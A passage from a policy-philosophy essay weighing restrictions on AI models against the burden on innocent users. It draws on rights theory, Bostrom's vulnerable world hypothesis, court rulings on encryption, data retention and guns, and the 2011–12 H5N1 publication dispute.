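The example does not fully support that conclusion. Bobby's bomb shows that a right to own weapons can be overridden at some level of danger, but not that it counts for nothing below that level. Bobby also differs from most users of an AI model. Unlike Joshua Quick, who has nothing in his garage that could explode, Bobby endangers his neighbours himself, because his bomb might go off by accident or a burglar might steal it. Hunt could therefore restrict him without blaming him for anyone else's conduct.

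The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2000) makes a similar point with a parody. He imagines a National Nuclear Weapons Association whose slogan is that tactical nuclear weapons don't kill people, people do. The slogan is true in a sense, but it leaves out how much some objects add to what a killer can do. LaFollette calls an object inherently dangerous if we can predict from its nature or design alone, without statistics, that it will cause harm. Nuclear weapons are inherently dangerous, and he thinks guns are too, because their inventors designed them to injure people. Cars also kill many people, but he does not consider them inherently dangerous because their makers try to make them safer.

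LaFollette concedes that guns are far less dangerous than weapons of mass destruction and seem to have legitimate uses. Anyone who wants to ban or seriously restrict them must therefore show how risky they are. This requirement applies even more strongly to a general AI model, which nobody designed to injure people. Defenders of a restriction need evidence of how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon, not just that someone could use it to make one.

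Some libertarians accept that a private person may not keep a nuclear bomb, but they don't reach that view by weighing costs and benefits. In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, the economist Walter Block and his co-author Matthew Block argue that the test is whether the owner can confine a weapon's force to the people it is aimed at. A bazooka passes because its owner could use it purely in self-defence. A hydrogen bomb fails because anyone who set it off in a city would kill bystanders. The answer depends on how crowded the place is. If 1,000 people lived evenly spaced across Jupiter, each would be allowed an atomic bomb, while in a world as crowded as a packed phone booth, the law could ban even knives.

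By this test, a contagious germ made as a weapon is illegitimate almost anywhere, since nobody can aim it. But Block exempts things that are not weapons, such as nuclear power stations and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses, although an accident at either could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. He also thinks it absurd to outlaw stockpiles of every material that could go into a bomb, though he admits he has no exact rule for how close to complete a bomb must be before the law may intervene. Knowledge of biology is further from a finished weapon than a stockpile of uranium is. The test would therefore forbid the attacker's germ but allow the AI model that helped make it, however many people might die. This line is clear, but it helps only if the authorities can find the germ before somebody uses it.

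### Easy nukes

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most developed argument for acting earlier. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if one had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

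In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb. He could hardly have kept it secret, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the American government had closed every university physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method themselves. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for keeping the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version because in the other one law and order collapses altogether.

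Bostrom uses the story to define what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability. The definition assumes that the world stays roughly as it is, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. A small fraction of people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would cause mass destruction even if it did them great harm. A Type-1 vulnerability exists if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in this condition, these people would very probably devastate civilisation. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

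The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and civilisation might too. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that would kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

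He finds it plausible that the residual is more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. They might want revenge or money, suffer from delusions, or be curious to see what would happen. A group this size hardly matters for most crimes, because the world could absorb the tragedy of 8,000 extra murderers, but it matters a great deal if a single success is enough to cause mass casualties. The threat of prison cannot deter these people, since by definition they don't mind the consequences to themselves.

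A restriction that stops only some attackers does the most good while an attack is still difficult. Suppose ten people try, and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is a little under 10 per cent, and stopping five of them cuts it to about 5 per cent. If the weapon is so easy to make that each has an even chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent, and stopping five lowers it only to about 97 per cent. Such a restriction would therefore do almost no good in a world of easy nukes, where the moral case for doing something is overwhelming.

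Bostrom's argument therefore takes him well beyond restrictions on access. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He also predicts that, once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He is not recommending this, but it would come much closer to punishing the innocent than any filter does.

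For dangers short of that, Bostrom suggests milder measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and licences for amateur biology. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. A hosted AI model differs from an open-weight one in much the same way. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether any technology will ever create such a vulnerability, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will. He says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance, because he considers them well known, and does not judge whether its benefits would outweigh them.

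### A calculation with invented numbers

The following invented figures illustrate how a standard like Huemer's treats ordinary and catastrophic harm. An AI model has 100 million users, of whom ten a year intend serious harm. A restriction stops five of the ten, but every user loses an hour a year to refused questions and workarounds.

The lost time comes to 100 million hours, or about 11,400 person-years. If a typical victim of an attack would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that equals about 285 lives. If rights require the benefit to be ten times the burden, the restriction must save 2,850 lives a year.

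| What each of the five stopped acts would have done | Expected lives saved a year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Killed one person | 5 | Fails |
| Had a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people | 50,000 | Passes |
| Had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people | 50 | Fails |

So a believer in rights can consistently oppose the restriction as a way to prevent single murders and support it as a way to prevent plagues. But the number of victims alone is not enough to justify the restriction. The last two rows both involve a million deaths and differ only in the probability that the act succeeds. The restriction breaks even when each act it stops has about a 1 in 1,750 chance of succeeding.

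The weight given to rights matters less here than the chance of success. If rights got no extra weight, the restriction would need to save only 285 lives, and it would still fail in the last row. If the benefit had to be a hundred times the burden, the restriction would need to save 28,500 lives, and it would still pass in the second row. The verdict in every row is the same anywhere between these two thresholds, but a 1,000-fold difference in the chance of success reverses it.

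Experience would settle that disagreement only slowly. With no restriction, ten people a year would make an attempt. If each had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of a decade without a catastrophe. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, a decade without one would be almost certain. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

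The example also favors the restriction by assuming that the five people give up, when some of them might use an open-weight model instead. Like the earlier calculation about wasted minutes, it leaves out lost research and converts the sum of many small burdens into a number of lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontologists are still working out how to compare one death with a million headaches.

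### Arbitrary thresholds and uncertain harms

The multiplier of ten was arbitrary, and Alexander's main objection to threshold deontology is that every such number is. If torture becomes permissible to save 1,000 people, it is hard to say why the number isn't 900 or 2,000. Thresholds also have odd implications. If the threshold is 1,000 and only 999 people are in danger, it might be permissible to put one more person in danger, because it would then be permissible to kill an innocent person to save all 1,000. Similarly, an official who wanted to restrict an AI model could add speculative harms to the list until the total was high enough.

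One reply is that people routinely rely on distinctions with vague boundaries. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men plainly are. Five lives and 50,000 lives fall on opposite sides of any threshold that most people would consider, though this reply doesn't help with cases near the threshold. The objection also holds that a threshold deontologist may only be a consequentialist who gives extra weight to certain wrongs. This may well be true of the sliding-scale version, but it matters little in a policy dispute, because the extra weight still protects people from small gains made at their expense.

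Absolutists avoid choosing a number of lives, but they still have to choose a probability. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences. No court is ever completely certain of guilt, so if the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of innocence, nobody may be sent to prison. If it applies only when innocence is certain, it almost never applies. If courts may convict above some level of confidence, each conviction may be permissible on its own, but together they make it practically certain that the courts will punish someone innocent.

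A company that treats "never help a mass murderer" as absolute has the same problem. Any answer about biology has some tiny chance of helping one, so the company must refuse them all if every chance counts, but may answer nearly everything if only certainty counts. If it instead accepts a risk of one in a billion per answer, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of a billion answers helps a murderer is about 63 per cent. The philosopher Christian Tarsney adds in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a cut-off for probability seems as arbitrary as one for the number of lives.

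An absolutist might answer that intention is what matters. A pilot who bombs a military target may foresee civilian deaths without intending them, and a company may foresee that a few of its customers are dangerous while intending only to help the rest. Huemer replies that people can't be completely certain even of their own intentions. The problem also returns whenever someone intends to harm a person who may or may not be innocent.

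A comparison with the courts partly supports restriction. Nearly everyone accepts a justice system that will inevitably punish a few innocent people, and being refused an answer is a far smaller harm than being sent to prison. But courts try to find out who is guilty, and since a rule that covers everyone does not, it needs a better justification than that mistakes are unavoidable.

### Catastrophes that nobody can check

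If a large enough disaster can justify a restriction, anyone who wants the restriction has a motive to imagine a large disaster. If each act stopped in the invented example could have killed all eight billion people alive, the restriction would be justified even if each act had only a 1 in 14 million chance of succeeding. Nobody could determine by experiment whether the true chance was 1 in 14 million or 1 in 14 billion, and at 1 in 14 billion the restriction would be far from justified.

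Two scholars argued that if the death penalty deters enough murders, the state must use it. The law professor Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* that accepting a threshold at which rights give way to preventing catastrophe does not commit anyone to capital punishment, even if it is proven to deter. Likewise, someone who accepts such a threshold can still ask whether a particular AI restriction would prevent the catastrophe in question, and whether a milder one would be enough.

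The economist Robin Hanson doubts that extreme cases are a good guide. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he recalls the legal warning that bad cases make bad law. He points out that there are unlikely disasters on both sides, and that it may be very hard to weigh one that calls for more government against one that calls for less. Bostrom himself grants an example of the second kind, that total surveillance could help a despotic regime protect itself from rebellion. Restricting AI might similarly delay a vaccine that would have stopped a natural epidemic.

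Hanson also questions whether small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, as many people in technology believe. He has yet to see a data series that shows it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg compared weapons by a standard index of lethality and found that a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

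This is a good reason to doubt that the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker evidence about a new technology, because easy nukes would not have shown up in the data before someone invented them. Cost per dollar may also mislead. An Overcoming Bias reader replied that thieves don't pay for the weapons they steal, and an attacker who gets expert advice from a cheap AI model hasn't paid for the expert's training either.

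Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, warns against dismissing a danger because it sounds absurd. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea fanciful until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, at which point one of them could burn the whole place down with a spark and a little oxygen.

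Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis", the opposite of Bostrom's view, holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end almost inevitable, even with governments as limited as they are now. People who assume a friendly world want science to go ahead freely, with bans only on plainly harmful uses such as leaded petrol, while people who suspect a vulnerable one want controls much earlier. Nielsen held the first view for most of his life but now doubts that open research should continue without limit for ever. Since nobody knows which world we live in, it is probably sensible to require more evidence for more burdensome restrictions. A rough estimate might justify refusing a narrow set of questions about making a virus more contagious, but not tagging everyone on Earth.

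### Reducing the number of attackers

A government could try to reduce the number of people who want to kill. This would almost entirely avoid the objection about innocent people, provided the government did not spy on everyone to find them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that people join the apocalyptic residual because of what happens to them, and he thinks totalitarianism drives many of them there. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who, as a student, watches Red Guards beat her father to death and years later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

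Ćirković proposes working against totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged. He also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which lines of research to avoid. He warns that Bostrom's remedy could make the problem worse, because surveillance that becomes tyrannical would produce more people who hate the world enough to destroy it. The warning is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how many real attackers tyranny produces.

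Bostrom had already estimated that halving the residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need in order to devastate civilisation. It might be one, several hundred or many thousands. If each power of ten is equally likely, halving the number of attackers makes a difference only when the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 per cent of a range spanning six powers of ten and 10 per cent of a range spanning three.

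But the same arithmetic applies to a filter that stops half of all attackers, so Bostrom's reasoning counts equally against many of the restrictions that people defend by citing him. Ćirković replies that even a partial reduction would gain time, and that most attacks probably need several people working together. Bostrom sees more promise in restricting a dangerous technology in its early years, when only specialists with the right equipment can use it. Screening the staff of a few laboratories could then reduce the risk noticeably while burdening a few thousand people instead of everyone.

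## Court rulings on encryption and other measures that burden everyone

A government can screen the staff of a few laboratories because it can find them. It cannot pick out criminals who use encryption this way, and the software that hides their messages also protects everyone else's. To read the criminals' messages, a government often has to change the software for all its users. European judges have ruled on whether governments may do this, and on whether they may make companies store records of everybody's calls and messages. American judges have faced a similar problem with guns.

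Rulings like these cannot settle whether a restriction is morally right, because judges apply a legal text. They may have to uphold an unjust measure because the constitution allows it, or strike down a good one because the legislature had no power to pass it. But European courts also test whether a restriction is proportionate: whether it pursues a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim, and does no more harm than the aim justifies. The moral dispute is about much the same questions. If judges who have heard both sides find that a milder measure would achieve the aim, that finding is useful in a moral argument too, though it is only as good as the evidence they had. Their verdict that a measure violates a right is less useful there, because it depends on which rights the text protects.

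### How police access weakens encryption for everyone

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys that unscramble a message, so the company carrying it cannot read it. To give the police what engineers call exceptional access, the company must keep a copy of the keys or build some other way round the encryption.

*Keys Under Doormats*, by Neumann and fourteen other computer scientists and security experts (2015), makes the best-known argument against exceptional access, meaning a guaranteed way for law enforcement to read encrypted data. They did not object to lawful surveillance orders. They begin with forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each key immediately after use so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access would require somebody to keep the means of decrypting old messages, and a single theft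 could expose years of them.

An access system also makes software more complicated, and any new feature can interact with others to create security holes. Hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to add such a system, and testing it would be unusually hard because the police would normally use it in secret.

Finally, somebody has to guard the keys. Engineers usually protect a valuable key by storing it offline or splitting it among several people, but neither is practical if the police want data quickly. Anyone who stole the keys could read whatever the police could. Chinese agents had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets before Neumann and colleagues wrote. In November 2024 the FBI said that hackers working for China had entered American telephone companies' networks and copied information that the companies had collected under court orders.

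Even a perfectly secure access system would leave open which governments may use it. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, the Chinese police may demand the same access as the British police. Neumann and colleagues think this may be the greatest obstacle to such a system.

A warrant limits whose messages the police may read, but it does not stop a thief who finds the same weakness in the encryption. The risk therefore extends to people whom no judge would let the police investigate. Weakening encryption is closer to the gun ban that Huemer opposes than to a speed limit, because it takes away some of people's protection against crime.

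Crummett and Swenson's reply to Huemer also applies here, since people might be safer on balance if the police caught enough criminals by reading their messages. Neumann and colleagues don't estimate how often keys would leak or how much harm the leaks would do, so they cannot rule this out. By default, Apple holds the keys to much of what its customers store in iCloud, and most of them seem content with the risk. But they can opt out, and a general access law would remove that choice.

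### The police and child-protection reply

The police can answer that they are asking for nothing new. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. A company that adopts end-to-end encryption decides to create a place that police can't search even with a warrant, and the spokesperson thinks elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions.

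The case for such measures is strongest when they are aimed at child abuse. Abused children often cannot report the abuse, and pictures of it may be the only evidence that reaches the police. A service cannot find those pictures if it cannot inspect the content it carries. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such pictures from the internet, says that software for matching known images already works and protects privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

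In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, tried to design a form of access that would avoid the technical objections. They suggested that a messaging company could secretly add a police officer to a suspect's conversation. The encryption would stay intact, and nobody would hold a master key that a thief could steal. But the company would have to build an app that could deceive users about who was in a conversation, and everyone would run that same app. The proposal would therefore reduce the risk to innocent users but not remove it.

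Neumann and colleagues also say that the police have raised false alarms before. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that at least 60 per cent of wiretaps would be unintelligible within three years, but the police became much better at surveillance over the next two decades. That record is less reassuring than it was in 2015, since some of the largest messaging services now use end-to-end encryption by default. The police can still search a suspect's phone or trace whom he contacted, but neither helps much if they have no suspect.

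### Podchasov v. Russia

In July 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide whatever was needed to decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. All six had turned on Telegram's end-to-end encrypted "secret chats". Telegram replied that it could not comply without creating a back door that weakened encryption for all its users. One Moscow court fined the company, and another ordered the authorities to block the app, although it kept working. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the order with 34 other people. The Russian courts dismissed their complaint, ruling that the order did not affect their rights.

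In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Podchasov's right to private life. The court accepted that the Russian law at issue had legitimate aims, including protecting national security and preventing crime, and considered whether the means were necessary in a democratic society.

The law made companies store the contents of everyone's communications for six months, and records of who contacted whom for a year, even where there was no reason to suspect the person. It also gave the security services direct remote access to what the companies stored. Officers needed a court's permission but did not have to show it to the company or anyone else, and the judges thought this made the system particularly prone to abuse.

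On the duty to decrypt, the judges acknowledged that criminals use encryption and that this can hamper investigations. But it appeared that Telegram could not make secret chats readable for six suspects without weakening the encryption for everyone, including people who posed no threat. Criminals might also exploit the weakness. The judges noted that Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency had called for solutions that leave encryption intact. They concluded that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages "risks amounting to" a duty to weaken encryption for all users, and was therefore disproportionate.

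This closely resembles the objection that a society should not burden innocent people because of a few criminals. The judges did not treat it as decisive in every case, since they also said that privacy must sometimes give way to preventing crime. They relied on what experts had told them about the technology, and hedged it with words such as "apparently" and "allegedly". If engineers found a way to reach only the suspects' messages, the ruling would not clearly forbid it. But this part of the reasoning does not depend on Russia's poor safeguards, so a government with honest judges and strict warrants would still have to explain why it was weakening everybody's encryption.

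### The British demand to Apple

Britain may soon have to give that explanation. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to. As Martin recounts, the British government gave Apple a secret order, called a technical capability notice, to retain the ability to read iCloud accounts. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from all its British customers, who had done nothing wrong. American customers lost Fable 5 in a similar way when an order about foreigners led Anthropic to suspend the model.

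Under American pressure, the Home Office dropped its first demand, which covered customers in both countries, and issued another covering only British users, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. Apple challenged the new notice in July 2026. The government refused to admit that any notice existed until 19 November, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that one did in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, along with a claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. Britain is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so Podchasov is likely to feature in the argument.

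The government says it never has direct access to a company's systems, which is a real difference from Russia. But the notice affects every British customer who wanted the stronger protection, whether or not the police ask for their data.

### Scanning private messages in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would have let authorities force companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics call it Chat Control. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its version. A temporary law lets companies voluntarily scan messages, except those with end-to-end encryption, until 3 April 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

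Negotiators are now trying to agree on a permanent law. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a dispute over whether companies may choose to scan all their users or must scan only suspects. The Parliament wants compulsory searches of particular people, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search everyone's messages for known images, new images, and signs that an adult is grooming a child.

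Scanning for new illegal images produces more false positives than scanning for known ones. Software finds known images by comparing pictures with a database, and makes few mistakes. It can find new ones only by estimating whether a picture is illegal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service carries a billion pictures a day, of which one in a million is illegal, and that its software catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags one innocent picture in every thousand. It would find 900 illegal pictures a day and flag about a million innocent ones. Somebody would then have to look through other people's private photographs to find the illegal ones.

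In June 2026, the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law. But the Irish government, which chairs the Council, has since proposed removing their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a leaked document described in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association fears that this would permit client-side scanning, which leaves the encryption intact but uses software on the sender's phone to check each message before it is encrypted. Breyer (2026), a prominent campaigner against the law, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but on 2 December they were still far from agreement.

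"Voluntary" here means that the company can choose, and nobody asks the users. The association's president, Stefan von Raumer, argues that letting companies decline to carry out mass surveillance doesn't make it compatible with the rule of law. Users who dislike it can at least move to an encrypted service, as long as the law continues to leave such services alone.

### Storing records of everyone's communications

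The EU's Court of Justice, which is separate from the European Court of Human Rights, has ruled for more than a decade on a milder burden, the mandatory retention of communications records. A 2006 EU directive made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the contents, for between six months and two years in case the police needed them. The Court struck down the directive in 2014, in Digital Rights Ireland, partly because it covered people with no link, even a remote one, to serious crime. In 2016, in Tele2 Sverige, it held that national laws could not require "general and indiscriminate" retention to fight crime either, though they could require companies to keep records about particular groups or places connected with serious crime.

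Several governments objected that this left them exposed to terrorism. The Court made an exception in La Quadrature du Net in October 2020. A state may order companies to keep everyone's records if it has solid grounds for believing that it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the state can renew it if the threat persists. A court or an independent body with the power to make binding decisions must be able to check that the threat exists and that the state has respected the limits.

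This resembles the reply that mass casualties change the moral calculation. Like a threshold deontologist, the Court protects people against a general burden until the danger is grave enough. It sets that threshold by the kind of danger, not the number of deaths, and has resisted attempts to lower it. In 2022 it considered the case of Graham Dwyer, whom an Irish jury had convicted of murder partly on the basis of phone records. The Court held that even very serious crime does not count as a threat to national security, so Ireland could not make companies keep everyone's records to solve murders. The Irish courts still upheld Dwyer's conviction.

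The Court also asks for less justification when the burden is lighter. In 2024 it allowed France to require companies to keep the internet addresses of all their customers to catch people who pirate films and music, as long as nobody could use the records to build a detailed picture of someone's private life. This approach is much like the sliding threshold some philosophers favour.

The conditions on the exception would be hard to meet for a danger like the one Bostrom describes. A particular terrorist threat can pass, but if a technology will always let a few people kill millions, the threat is permanent, and a temporary measure becomes permanent through repeated renewal. France shows how this can happen with terrorism. Its highest administrative court accepted in 2021 that the threat justified keeping everyone's records, provided that the government regularly reassessed it. The government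 ordered a year's retention that October and renewed the order a year later. Regular review still forces a government to produce new evidence, which most AI restrictions don't require anyone to do.

These laws are only partly comparable to restrictions on AI, because keeping a record of a call does not stop anyone from making one. In that respect, the laws are closer to Mill's register of poisons than to a filter that refuses questions. If the Court requires a grave and present danger before it allows records to be kept on everyone, it might well require at least as much for a state ban on an ordinary use of AI. But communications records reveal a great deal about people's lives, so the Court might consider a ban that did not intrude on privacy to be a lighter burden.

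### Dangerous weapons and dangerous people

Unlike European law, American law directly protects guns, even though they are dangerous. In District of Columbia v. Heller (2008), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep guns for self-defence, and struck down Washington's handgun ban. The majority accepted that handguns kill many people, but thought the Constitution had taken a complete ban "off the table". The complaint that a rule burdens innocent people therefore succeeds for handguns in the United States, but would fail in most of Europe. The difference comes from legal texts and national history, and does not show which side is morally right.

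Heller also limited the right to bear arms. It protects weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes, but legislatures can still ban "dangerous and unusual" ones, such as machine guns. The law can therefore forbid bombs regardless of the owner's character, while ordinary pistols stay legal. But how common a weapon is depends partly on the law. Justice Stephen Breyer noted in dissent that if Congress had never restricted machine guns, many people might own them, and the Constitution would then protect them. A similar test for AI would reward companies for releasing dangerous capabilities before legislators noticed them.

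United States v. Rahimi (2024) concerned a law that restricted certain people rather than a type of weapon. Zackey Rahimi had assaulted his girlfriend in a car park and fired a gun as she escaped. A Texas court issued a restraining order after finding that he had committed family violence and was likely to do so again. Federal law forbids people under such orders to have guns, and the police later found a pistol and a rifle in his home. The Supreme Court upheld the law as it applied to him by eight votes to one, holding that the state may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to pose a credible threat to another person's safety.

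In Rahimi, Chief Justice John Roberts relied on old laws that let a magistrate make a person suspected of planning violence post a bond, which he would lose if he broke the peace. The magistrate needed evidence about that person, and the bond was temporary. Roberts noted that the modern law likewise does not restrict the general public. He also rejected the government's broader claim that it could disarm anyone who was not "responsible", because the word's meaning was unclear. The ruling therefore supports Hunt's view that only the risk from a particular person can justify coercion, at least where there is time for a hearing. It does not help a provider that knows only that a stranger has asked about cell membranes.

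In Rahimi, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress may disarm a whole category of people without a finding about each person. In October 2025 it agreed to consider one such category, users of illegal drugs, in United States v. Hemani.

Two rulings from 2025 concern gun suppliers. In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Court upheld a rule that extended serial numbers and background checks to some home gun-building kits. The Court was interpreting a statute, not the Second Amendment, but the rule is a modern version of Mill's register, since honest buyers can still get the kits. In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos, Mexico sued American gunmakers for supplying dealers they allegedly knew were selling to traffickers. The Court unanimously threw the case out because knowing that some customers will break the law does not amount to helping them do it. A supplier has to take part in the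 crime with the aim of making it succeed. This is close to Simester and von Hirsch's idea of normative involvement, although the Court was applying a statute that shields gunmakers from most such suits.

### A right to compute

The United States once regulated encryption as a weapon, and in the 1990s its export rules required a licence to publish strong encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish his own, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that source code can be a form of expression and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The courts have therefore not settled whether the Constitution protects publishing a dangerous program. A model's weights are harder to defend as expression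 than source code, because people can read code to learn how it works but can learn very little from billions of numbers.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, limits government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes. Its definition of these resources includes hardware, software and machine-learning systems. Any such restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, which the Act defines as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Examples in the Act include protecting people from fraud and from harmful deepfakes. The Act also requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to have a policy for managing the risks.

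American courts apply almost the same test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that censor speech because of its content. Preventing a plague would surely count as a compelling interest. Montana would have to show that its restriction was necessary, which would be difficult if people could get the same help from an open-weight model published elsewhere. It would also have to show that a milder rule, such as a ban on one narrow kind of biological model, would not be enough. The test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, as Huemer's standard does, but it does not require the benefit to be many times the harm.

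The Act is weaker than its name suggests. It binds Montana's state and local governments but not companies, so Anthropic may still refuse to answer any question there. It cannot override federal law, so it would not have affected the export controls of June 2026. The phrase "lawful purposes" may also leave a gap, because a legislature could outlaw a use of AI and then argue that the Act no longer covers it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has published its own version, and legislators in Ohio and New Hampshire have proposed similar measures.

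## Case histories from dual-use biology

American officials began restricting dangerous biology long before AI models could answer questions about it. They have asked journals to withhold results, stopped funding some experiments and licensed the people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. These cases resemble the AI dispute more closely than wiretaps or handguns do, because they involve the same feared harm and much of the same knowledge.

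### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that seldom infects people but kills many of those it does infect. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, but in 2011 two teams altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts.

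The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do. The board advises the government on legitimate research that others could misuse, but it cannot stop a journal from publishing. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The research might help with vaccines or spotting dangerous mutations in wild birds, but according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board did not think these benefits justified the risk of misuse. The board still wanted people with a legitimate need to receive the full details.

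The board was in effect proposing a trusted access scheme, and the proposal lasted about three months. After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries wrote a letter calling for both papers to be published in full. The government then asked the board to consider revised versions with more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared that year.

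Most board members had decided that the viruses were less dangerous than they first seemed. But Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012): "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no international system for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one, so the board had to choose between telling everybody and almost nobody. A company that promises vetted scientists access to a restricted AI model also needs a system for getting it to them, and if that system works badly, most of them will be unable to use the model.

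Scientists who opposed limits also argued that the death rate was misleading. The virologist Peter Palese pointed out that officials counted people sick enough to go to hospital and missed those with mild infections. Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley replied that blood surveys supported a rate between 30 and 80 per cent. The board's case did not depend on a rate that high, because a virus that infected a billion people and killed 1 per cent of them would kill ten million.

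### From a funding pause to a ban

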